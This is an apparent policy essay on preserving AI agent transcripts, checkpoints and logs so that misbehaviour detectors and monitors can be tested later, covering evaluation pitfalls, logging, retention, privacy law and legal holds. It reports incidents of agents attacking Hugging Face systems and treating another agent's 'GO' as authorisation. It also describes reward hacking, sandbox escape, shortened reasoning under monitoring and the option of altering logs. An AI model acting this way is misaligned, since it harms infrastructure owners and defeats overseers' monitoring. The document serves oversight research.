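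An alarm may also come too late for any response. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examines monitors that read a model while it writes, using cases where the model gets stuck repeating itself. Monitors with the same AUC can raise their first alarm well before the repetition starts, just before it or after it. Probes on Apertus and Llama models usually gave advance warning, but those on Mistral models mostly raised the alarm after the repetition had begun. None of six simple methods, which needed no training and used only the text or the model's confidence, gave advance warning much more often than alarms raised at random.

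Other alarms are correct but unnecessary because the behaviour would have faded anyway. The medical equivalent is overdiagnosis, which means finding tumours that would never have caused trouble. UKCTOCS shows little sign of it, since cancer was about equally common in all three groups. It may be more of a problem in AI training, which often removes bad behaviour. In Anthropic's search of old rollouts, Claude Mythos 5 argued its way around constraints less often late in training than early on. A developer who had stopped training at the first alarm might have interrupted this improvement.

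Unlike doctors, AI researchers can copy a flagged checkpoint, correct one copy and continue training the other as planned. If the behaviour disappears from both, the correction was unnecessary. The second training run could be expensive for a frontier model, so developers may have to try this on smaller models or for a limited number of steps.

A detector can also become less accurate when developers penalise the behaviour it flags. Suppose that a model cheats openly in 1% of rollouts and in a hidden way in another 0.1%, and that a detector catches all the open cheating and none of the hidden kind. Its true-positive rate is 91%. The developer then penalises every flagged rollout, and open cheating falls to 0.05% while hidden cheating stays at 0.1%. The model cheats much less, but the detector catches only a third of the remaining cheating, even though the model has learned no new way to hide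 it. If the model did learn one, the detector would catch an even smaller share.

Even when the detector is not part of the reward, developers favour misbehaviour that it misses if they adjust the training data until the alarms stop, or release whichever of ten candidate models sets off the fewest alarms. One safeguard is to keep at least one detector out of all training and selection decisions, but the developer then cannot use that detector to improve the model, even when it finds a real problem.

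Some models also behave differently when informed about a monitor. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning after OpenAI told it that its reasoning was being monitored. At the highest reasoning settings, some successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. A detector invented after an archived model was trained could not have been described in that model's training data, but it may be described in the training data of future models.

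### Running the detector silently

After a good retrospective result, a developer can run the frozen detector on live traffic. The detector scores each new run and stores its alarms, but nobody uses them to stop a run or change a model. Piet and colleagues regard direct tests on user traffic as the most accurate way to measure how a detector holds up over time, though privacy restrictions kept them from running such tests.

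A silent trial avoids several of the faults described above. The detector's training data cannot include incidents that have not happened yet, and the detector scores every run before anyone decides which ones to keep. It is also tested on current models and users, with misbehaviour at its true rate. The developer learns how many alarms its staff would receive each day, how long each alarm takes to arrive and how much the detector costs to run. Since nobody acts on the alarms, staff can also see how often flagged behaviour leads to harm and how often it stops by itself.

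To get these results, reviewers have to read a random sample of the alarms and of the runs without alarms. A trial of 10 million runs with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms, which is enough to estimate that rate precisely. The developer would learn much less about rare, severe misbehaviour. Anthropic's widest search found four serious incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. If incidents were that rare in live traffic, 10 million runs would have only about an 8% chance of containing one. The developer can insert known examples into the traffic, but then it is partly testing on old or staged cases again.

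A silent trial can also do harm, because the developer may let harmful behaviour continue after the detector has flagged it. Existing safeguards should therefore stay on, and the developer should decide beforehand which alarms are serious enough to act on during the trial. For the most dangerous work, a silent trial may be unacceptable. UK AISI paused its riskiest evaluations after agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people. It introduced real-time monitoring, among other changes, before resuming most evaluation work, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

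To find out whether the alarms prevent harm, the developer eventually has to act on them. It could act on alarms in a randomly chosen half of runs, keep the existing safeguards in both halves and compare how much harm occurs. Such a trial may have to be very large. In UKCTOCS, a trial of ovarian cancer screening, researchers planned their final analysis around 591 deaths in the unscreened group, and no developer could wait for hundreds of serious AI incidents. A trial is more realistic for frequent, minor harms, such as deleted files that users have to restore. Even then, agents that share files or messages would need to be in the same half, since stopping one could change what the others do.

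## What developers need to record, keep and share

To test a detector on old material, researchers have to establish what an agent did, when and under what conditions, and how comparable agents behaved. Developers should plan their logs with these later tests in mind.

### What to record for each run

| Field | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Model, checkpoint and compressed build | Replay, which needs the exact weights |
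| Full prompt, system prompt and version of the agent software | Replay, and comparison of runs under the same instructions |
| Raw reasoning | Tests of monitors that read it, and replay of all later text |
| Tool calls and outputs | Checks of the agent's claims against what happened |
| Sampling settings (such as how randomly the model picks words) and reasoning budget | Resampling under the original conditions |
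| Time of each action | Onset and lead time |
| Version of the task and its environment | Re-running the task, and finding out whether it was possible |
| Reward and version of the scoring code | Finding out whether training encouraged the behaviour |
| Links to sub-agents, and the sender of each message | Tracing an act to its origin, and counting independent cases |
| A login credential unique to the run | Matching network logs to transcripts |
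| Monitors in operation, with versions and scores | Distinguishing a run without alarms from a run without monitors |
| Reviewers' decisions and reasons | Distinguishing a missed case from a dismissed alarm |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the system prompt and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that using ChatGPT's versions of both can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same cybersecurity test by a factor of more than 100. Without a record of the setup, researchers could mistake this effect for a difference between models. Agents that used more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board, so agents with small reasoning budgets would make poor controls.

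OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. A detector could seem to recognise misbehaving agents when it was only recognising unsolved tasks. Researchers can check for this only if the archive identifies each task and records earlier results on it.

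Rewards help explain where a behaviour came from. OpenAI searched old rollouts from a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the model had received a positive reward for such probing. Without the rewards, the transcripts would have shown the increase but not that training had encouraged it.

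OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times of individual actions with the time and computing power available. It did retrieve exact times for 20 tool calls, which the researchers used to check their own estimates. Recording the times during the run would have been much easier.

Agents may also act on one another's instructions. In one run, an agent recognised that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A transcript reader who didn't know who had sent the message might conclude that a person had approved the attack. Wijk and colleagues also found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs had assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent, so they are not independent cases.

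Developers should keep logging after an alarm. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed alarms about flawed training environments as false positives. If the archive keeps only the reviewer's mistaken verdict as the label, a later detector that correctly flags the same environment will be marked wrong.

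Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, arrive at similar requirements by asking what causes incidents. They distinguish system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as malicious text on a web page; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To find the causes, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools, which developers could easily overlook. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent sometimes gives generic advice because a limit on requests stops it from looking up a customer's orders. If the log leaves out the refused request, the agent will seem to have ignored the orders.

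### Which runs and checkpoints to keep

Text takes up so little space that a developer could afford to store every run, but privacy rules and users' deletion requests limit what it may keep. A retention plan could look like this:

| Material | What to keep |
|---|---|
| High-risk runs, such as tests of dangerous abilities, training with tools, and internal agents with wide access | Everything |
| Ordinary runs | A random share permanently, and the rest for a short period |
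| Checkpoints | One at fixed intervals, plus those just before and after each change in data, rewards or environments |
| Task environments | Every version, including withdrawn ones |

The random share supplies future controls, and the developer has to choose it before any person or monitor has flagged a run. If staff first moved flagged runs to a separate archive and then drew controls from what was left, the controls would lack the harmless runs that look most suspicious. In the earlier invented example of an old monitor and a new detector, the new detector's measured false-positive rate would then be 0.1% instead of the actual 0.3%.

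A simple way to choose which runs to keep is to combine each run's ID with a secret key, convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, and keep the run if the number is below 0.001. The choice can't depend on what the agent does, and an auditor with the key can check whether anyone has removed a run from the sample. The developer should record the threshold because it determines how many runs each stored run represents, which here is about 1,000. A run that later turns out to be a case should stay in the sample, with its new label.

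From 100 million runs, this method would keep about 100,000. If a detector flagged none of them and all were harmless, its false-positive rate would probably be below 0.003%. But the sample would contain few cases of serious misbehaviour. If 100 of the 100 million runs involved it, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including even one. Developers therefore have to find cases through searches, complaints and the high-risk runs.

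Measuring lead time requires earlier runs by the same agent, which are harder to preserve. If a developer keeps a random 1% of runs, only about two of an agent's 200 earlier runs will remain. Sampling by agent ID instead of run ID solves this for controls, because the developer then keeps every run by the chosen agents. Most agents that misbehave will not be in that sample, so the developer also needs to keep all recent runs for a fixed period, say 90 days. When someone discovers a case, staff can save that agent's history before it expires. A study of these records could not find a lead time longer than 90 days unless the agent was in the random sample.

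Intermediate checkpoints have helped Anthropic correct a training run. In February 2026, the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour, and changed the environments. The discarded part of a run like this is worth keeping because it contains reward hacking that arose naturally, and the corrected run from the same checkpoint provides a closely matched control.

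Checkpoints saved at fixed intervals can be too far apart. In the coding experiment, a warning sign appeared 40 steps before sustained reward hacking, and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would not have shown that the sign came first. A developer could save a checkpoint every 10 steps and, after a month, delete most of them but keep those around changes in training. If it keeps extra checkpoints because a model misbehaved, it should also keep checkpoints from the same steps of a comparable run that went well.

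The flawed version of an environment is also useful after the developer has fixed it. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. A developer that overwrites each flawed environment with the corrected version could not run this experiment.

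### Keeping the archive trustworthy

Agents must not be able to change the archive. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents realised they could edit or delete logs in their own workspaces, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative record. OpenAI stored its main transcripts elsewhere, but resetting a workspace still erased some recent activity from the agent's transcript. A safer system would copy each event, as it happens, to write-once storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions for a set period. No agent, and no service that agents can control, should have an account that can alter this storage.

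If developers copy records only after an incident, agents may already have altered them. OpenAI copied the main message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to a cluster that ran the package server. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. OpenAI had acted sooner after the earlier compromise, copying the affected server's storage on 5 July before rebuilding the server. If that copy includes the old message store, researchers may be able to recover the messages that the rebuild erased.

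Hashes can reveal tampering with stored records. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. If each entry's hash also depends on the previous one, removing or reordering old entries changes all the later hashes. The developer can give the latest hash to an outside organisation every day, so that even the developer's own staff can't rewrite the archive unnoticed. But a hash shows only that an entry hasn't changed since the system stored it. If an agent falsified a tool output before it reached the log, the false entry would have a valid hash, and only a comparison with records outside the agent's reach could expose it.

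The custodian should also record who has used each test set, which version of a detector they tested, and which results they saw. For the sealed portion, the custodian can run the detector and return only the final rates, so that nobody can tune the next version on individual misses.

Developers also have to keep sealed transcripts out of training data. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included Claude Mythos 5's review of the report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the review criticised the company's reliance on a mechanism for excluding data from training. The mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.

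### Anthropic's unrecorded alarms

The same risk report disclosed a large gap in Anthropic's logs. The company uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers neither blocked nor recorded anything on the platforms where people give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, produced around 133 million exchanges there in that time. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged exchange could reach a reviewer.

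The transcripts survived, so Anthropic could search them later. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered information that could be used harmlessly or harmfully.

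This is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones Sonnet 5 missed. If Anthropic has a list of all the red-teaming sessions in which testers asked for dangerous biological information, it can calculate what share Sonnet 5 flagged. That share would be an estimate of the true-positive rate for requests like the testers', though real attackers might phrase theirs differently.

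The old transcripts also don't show directly how well the classifiers would have worked at the time. Anthropic could find out by running the old classifiers on them, if it has kept the exact versions. A specimen bank should therefore hold old detectors as well as old models, so researchers can test whether a new detector improves on the one it would replace.

The gap also affected Anthropic's published risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It listed real-time classifiers and later monitoring among the safeguards. The Next Web reports that the company has since raised its rating of the February risk by one step, to low, and now thinks it more likely that other such gaps exist. An easy check is to send a harmless message written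 to trigger the classifier through every platform each day and see whether it reaches the review queue. This would probably have exposed the gap within days if the test had included the feedback platforms.

### OpenAI's locked model

OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and restricted it from research access. It described the model as a prototype it had never intended to release.

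The security case for locking the model away is strong. Agents running on it had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and gained control of parts of two companies' systems. Researchers who ran it again with working tools could cause another incident. Each additional person with access to the weights also makes theft more likely, and a developer can't recall stolen weights. The model was not a product, so customers lost nothing when it was locked away.

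But the restriction also rules out replay, so nobody can check whether a probe would have raised an alarm before the attack. Researchers also can't continue the runs from a chosen point. Anthropic did this with its own internal model and learned that the model's decision to stop an attack was much less reliable than it had seemed. Researchers can't find out whether OpenAI's model would have done worse in other circumstances, a question that was also outside the agreed scope of the investigation.

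Researchers can still test monitors on the text. OpenAI was not running its monitors on these evaluations at the time, but it found that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so this was not a test on an unseen incident.

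OpenAI could limit the loss to research without making the model generally available, as long as it keeps the encrypted weights and the key. Replay is the safest use, because the model processes old text and generates nothing. A small team could run the replay on a computer with no network connection and release only the probe's scores. Having the model write new replies is riskier, even with simulated tools, because the replies could contain working attack code. Giving it real tools is riskier still and may never be justified. Even replay requires someone to decrypt the weights, so OpenAI would have to decide whether the results are worth that risk.

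### What developers have promised

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. These weights are one of the most valuable kinds of specimen, but the commitment may not cover intermediate checkpoints or experimental models. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. A commitment limited to released models would also exclude OpenAI's locked model.

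In late August 2026, both companies announced wider monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitors to read a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluations. For its more capable Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also plans to test alignment throughout a model's development, including in checkpoints that only its own staff use.

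Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. It has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal work by its frontier agents, and added a classifier that can block an action and end a test when a model tries to escape. It also asked outside organisations to monitor reasoning, actions and network activity continuously when they test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

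These are mostly commitments to monitor, which help with testing future detectors only if developers also keep the records. If a monitor finds nothing in a run and the developer then deletes the transcript, nobody can test a later detector on that transcript.

### What outside investigators need

In July 2026, METR listed the access that independent researchers would need to investigate serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list, and the table compares it with the access Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI.

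| Access METR wants | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search training data with language-model classifiers | None, because the behaviour's origins in training were out of scope |
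| For deeper investigations, retraining without parts of the data | None, for the same reason |

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI took six days on site, though the investigators had planned for two. They depended on OpenAI for practical help. Safety classifiers interfered with their analysis of the attack until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those classifiers. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

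OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so some of the others appear as paraphrases. Readers can learn from a paraphrase what an agent was planning, but it's a poor specimen for testing a monitor because the wording has changed. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

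METR (2026) sorts the data it holds into four levels of sensitivity. Published material is the least sensitive, followed by unpublished results from public models, then hidden reasoning and outputs from private models. The most sensitive level includes details of training and internal incidents. Many of the best specimens for testing detectors would belong to the two most sensitive levels, so developers are unlikely to publish them.

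Outside researchers could instead send a detector to the developer's custodian, who would run it on the sealed transcripts and return the rates. The researchers would not need to see any private text but would have to trust the custodian's labels and choice of runs. An independent auditor could check a random sample of the labels and run choices on site. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot on a different subject with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford.

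## Privacy rules and legal retention duties

A specimen bank needs ordinary conversations from months or years ago as controls. Privacy law and customer contracts lead developers to delete those conversations, often within 30 days. AI safety laws require developers to keep some records for years, but these are mostly reports and technical documents that a detector can't be run on.

### What the GDPR allows

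The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company that serves people in the EU stores information about them, and many chat logs contain such information. Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose can't freely use it for another. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form supplies the text to get an answer, and testing a detector is a different purpose. The GDPR makes an exception for scientific research, which it presumes to be compatible with the original purpose.

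In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. The draft lists six signs of genuine research: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to general knowledge, and the potential to do so. A commercial company can meet all six. The draft's example of work that is not genuine research is a retailer that analyses customers' purchases to plan its marketing and does not share the results.

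By these standards, a blind test of a frozen detector, with a written protocol and published results, is probably research. Routine tuning of a company's own monitor, with the results kept in-house, looks more like the retailer's analysis. The company might still be able to justify the tuning on security grounds, but it couldn't rely on the presumption for research.

Research also needs a legal basis. A developer can often rely on its original basis for collecting the data, but this may not work if that basis was consent to a narrower use. Information about a person's health and some other sensitive subjects needs a further justification, such as explicit consent or a specific law. This requirement complicates the use of chat archives, because people mention such things in conversations about almost anything.

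Storage limitation means that a company may keep personal data only as long as it needs them. With safeguards, it may keep data for research after the original purpose has ended. But the EDPB rules out storage for "generic" research, so a developer can't keep every chat in case it turns out to be useful, which is roughly how a specimen bank works. Naming an area of research, without a complete research plan, can be enough if the future studies are reasonably foreseeable. "Testing detectors of unauthorised actions by AI agents" might qualify, though no regulator appears to have ruled on such a case. The developer would also have to decide which categories of data it needs for those tests and regularly review whether it still needs them.

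Users can ask a company to erase their data. A researcher may refuse only if erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and must consider each request individually. The EDPB explains that such harm is harder to show in a study of many people than in one where each person's data matter a great deal. In a detector test, losing one of 100,000 controls makes almost no difference, so the developer would normally have to erase it. Losing one of 40 cases matters much more, and the developer might be able to refuse. Cases would then tend to stay in the archive while controls gradually disappear.

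### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

| Material | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise a 30-day policy |
| Saved business chats | The customer's administrators or users decide; up to 30 days after deletion | Until deletion, then up to 30 days |
| API traffic (requests from customers' own software) | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs by default | 30 days for the most capable models |
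| Zero-retention contracts | No customer content in the logs, with exceptions | Most customers must accept 30 days to use the most capable models |
| Flagged content | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years |

According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat may remain beyond 30 days if OpenAI has already de-identified it and separated it from the user's account. The company may also keep a copy of a temporary chat, which doesn't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days.

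*Anthropic Privacy Update* describes two retention periods for consumer chats, which depend on whether users let the company train on their conversations. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, it may keep the text and scores for the longer periods in the table. These longer periods also apply to its business customers.

Zero-retention contracts create the largest gap for studies of agents, because they can cover agents that do real work for companies. Both developers have begun to limit these contracts for safety reasons. Since 9 June 2026, most customers with such contracts have had to accept 30 days of storage to use Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slightly different versions of one forbidden prompt. Anthropic's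 staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags the content. A tamper-proof log records each access.

OpenAI's *Your data* similarly lets the company withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models. In one arrangement, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs that no person may read unless the law requires it. A new detector could perhaps score these logs, but labellers couldn't check whether its alarms were correct.

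### What deletion does to the control group

The users whose conversations remain are not a random sample. Some have agreed to let their conversations be used for training, and others have never deleted anything. People are probably more likely to delete conversations about health, money or relationships, and a detector may make unusual mistakes on those conversations.

Suppose 40% of a developer's harmless conversations come from users who agree to long storage, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of those conversations and 0.3% of the rest. The actual false-positive rate is 0.22% (0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 0.3%). A year later, only the first group's conversations remain, and a test on them gives 0.1%, less than half the actual rate. If the detector made more mistakes on the first group than on the rest, the test would overstate the rate instead.

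The developer can estimate the error by running the frozen detector on the most recent 30 days of traffic, while it still has both groups' text, and comparing the groups. If the overall rate is 2.2 times the rate among consenting users, it can multiply the result from the old archive by 2.2. This correction assumes that the ratio was the same when the old conversations took place, and it doesn't cover customers whose text the developer never stores.

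Keeping flagged conversations for longer can also bias the comparison between cases and controls. Under a policy like Anthropic's, an archive that is 18 months old could contain flagged conversations from all kinds of users but ordinary ones mainly from users who agreed to training. A detector might then separate the two groups by detecting business users, much as a cancer marker might detect blood from a surgical clinic. Researchers can avoid this by drawing both groups only from consenting users, but this leaves fewer cases. If 20 of 50 cases came from consenting users, the margin of error around a true-positive rate of 70% would grow from about 13 percentage points to 20.

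Deletion also leaves gaps in the histories needed to measure lead time. If each conversation has an independent 20% chance of deletion, all ten of a user's earlier conversations will survive only 11% of the time. Losing the conversation that would have triggered the first alarm makes the lead time look shorter. Many users delete either nothing or everything, so more complete histories would survive than this calculation suggests, but they would come from an even less typical group of users.

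### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

A lawsuit can put a company under a legal hold, a duty to preserve material that may become evidence, even if the company would normally delete it. In 2025, one covered a large share of ChatGPT's deleted conversations. The New York Times and other news publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In January, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, rejected their request that OpenAI preserve all its output logs. They renewed it, and on 13 May Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on. The order included logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete.

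According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as most API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero-retention contracts, whose text OpenAI had never stored.

In June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order requiring OpenAI to preserve user data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some people would want to delete their chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the surviving chats would underrepresent infringement. The publishers were worried about this bias, which would also concern anyone using the chats to test a detector.

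The parties later negotiated an end to the hold, as *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) describes. The court approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended as of 26 September, but it still had to keep the logs already set aside and preserve data from selected accounts. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

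When OpenAI last described its legal hold, in October 2025, it still had some user data from April to September of that year. Because the data includes chats that users had deleted, it could be a less biased sample of consumer use than an ordinary archive. But only a small legal and security team could access it, and only to meet legal obligations. The hold stopped OpenAI from deleting the chats, but it didn't give anyone permission to test detectors on them.

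The court also had to decide which of OpenAI's other logs the publishers could see. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work and hand over only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this proposal and Stein upheld the decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that logs without the plaintiffs' content, which would be the controls in a detector study, could also be relevant because they might bear on OpenAI's fair use defence.

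OpenAI had to produce 20 million logs out of tens of billions, after removing details that identified users. A protective order limits how the parties can use them. A random sample of that size would contain about 20 examples of a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations, but probably none of one that occurs once in 100 million. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Logs from before a safeguard are also useful for detector research, since later logs contain fewer examples of what the safeguard blocks.

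### What privacy protections hide from a detector

Developers can reduce the privacy risk of an archive in several ways, each of which limits later tests differently.

| Method | What a later detector loses |
|---|---|
| Redaction | Names, passwords, addresses and other details in the text |
| De-identification | Usually the link between one user's conversations |
| Keeping only scores | All the text |
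| Running the detector inside the developer's systems | Nothing while the text exists |
| Keeping internal and evaluation runs instead of user data | Ordinary customer use |

How much redaction harms a test depends on the method. Suppose an agent receives one password from its user, finds another in a file and uses the second without permission. If the developer replaces both passwords with the word "removed", the transcript no longer shows which one the agent used. Replacing them with "password A" and "password B" preserves that evidence. Either change would also alter the activations in a replay. A developer can measure the damage by running existing detectors on the original and redacted versions of recent transcripts before deleting the originals.

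De-identification removes the link between a transcript and a person's account. Each conversation stays readable, but this can hide patterns across conversations, such as the repeated prompts that concern Anthropic. Replacing each account name with a random code preserves these patterns, but if someone can reverse the code, the data usually still count as personal and users keep their rights over them. Free text is also hard to make fully anonymous, because a description of someone's job and illness may identify them without a name.

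A developer could also draw a random sample of conversations on the day they take place and de-identify them immediately. Later deletions by users would not bias the sample, because the developer could no longer link the conversations to those users. European law would require a legal basis for this and clear notice to users.

Keeping only scores protects privacy well but defeats most of the purpose of a specimen bank. If Anthropic deletes a flagged chat after two years and keeps its score for another five, researchers can see the old classifier's score but can't run a new classifier on the chat. They could still check, for example, how many of those chats a different threshold would have flagged.

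Having a custodian run outside detectors and return only the rates resembles an EDPB example in which a public agency lets approved researchers analyse pupils' records remotely but download only aggregated results. OpenAI offers a form of zero retention with automated safety monitoring, which requires customers to set up storage they control. Existing detectors can run when the text arrives, but a detector invented two years later could run only if the customer had kept the text and agreed to the test.

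Internal and evaluation runs are the easiest to keep because they usually contain little or no customer data. They also include many of the most serious known incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A small, de-identified sample of customer traffic could supply transcripts of normal behaviour for comparison, but the archive would be of little use for studying misbehaviour that occurs only with real customers.

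### What the law requires developers to keep

| Rule | What the developer must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality-management documents for high-risk systems | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems that are under the provider's control | 6 months |
| EU code of practice | Records of safety and risk management, and model documentation | 10 years |
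| EU code of practice | Reports on serious incidents | 5 years |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Unredacted audit reports | While a model is deployed, plus 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years |

None of these rules amounts to a general duty to archive transcripts or checkpoints. Article 19 of the EU AI Act comes closest. It applies to the logs that Article 12 requires high-risk systems to produce automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include some that employers use to choose between job applicants. A guide from the company Flux Point Studios advises recording only what the purposes in Article 12 require and replacing personal identifiers where possible. A log that follows this advice might show that an agent rejected an application at 10:42 without including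 the text that led to the decision. Privacy law can also require a company to delete the log in less than six months.

The ten-year retention period in Article 18 covers documents about a system, such as its technical description and the decisions of the bodies that certify it. The list, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, includes neither model weights nor transcripts of individual runs. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. An amendment to the AI Act postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

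The EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models, including those behind most AI agents, but binds only the companies that sign it. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the retention periods for incident reports and safety records. The code's transparency chapter, which the law firm Freshfields summarises, sets the ten-year retention period for model documentation. These records could help researchers reconstruct how a developer tested a model, and may include some sample outputs, but they can't replace the complete set of runs.

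The main US state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets and security, but they must keep the unredacted records for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer could meet both requirements without keeping any transcripts beyond those it needed for a report.

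The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require the work to take place on its premises. Those materials could include old transcripts if the developer still has them, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to keep any.

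The same law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a new detector that finds a two-year-old case could trigger a report. This makes old records more useful to the public, but it also gives developers a reason to delete them, as does the chance that a court will order their disclosure.

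### How long a study needs the records

The known incidents give a rough idea of how long logs need to be kept, although they occurred in evaluations, where limits on customer data don't apply. Anthropic discovered its April 2026 incident after about three months and its January incident after about seven. Logs kept for 30 days would have included neither, and logs kept for six months would have included only the April one. When Anthropic found that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for almost a year on its feedback platforms, it could check the old exchanges because it still had the text. A 30-day limit would have left it with only about the last month of text.

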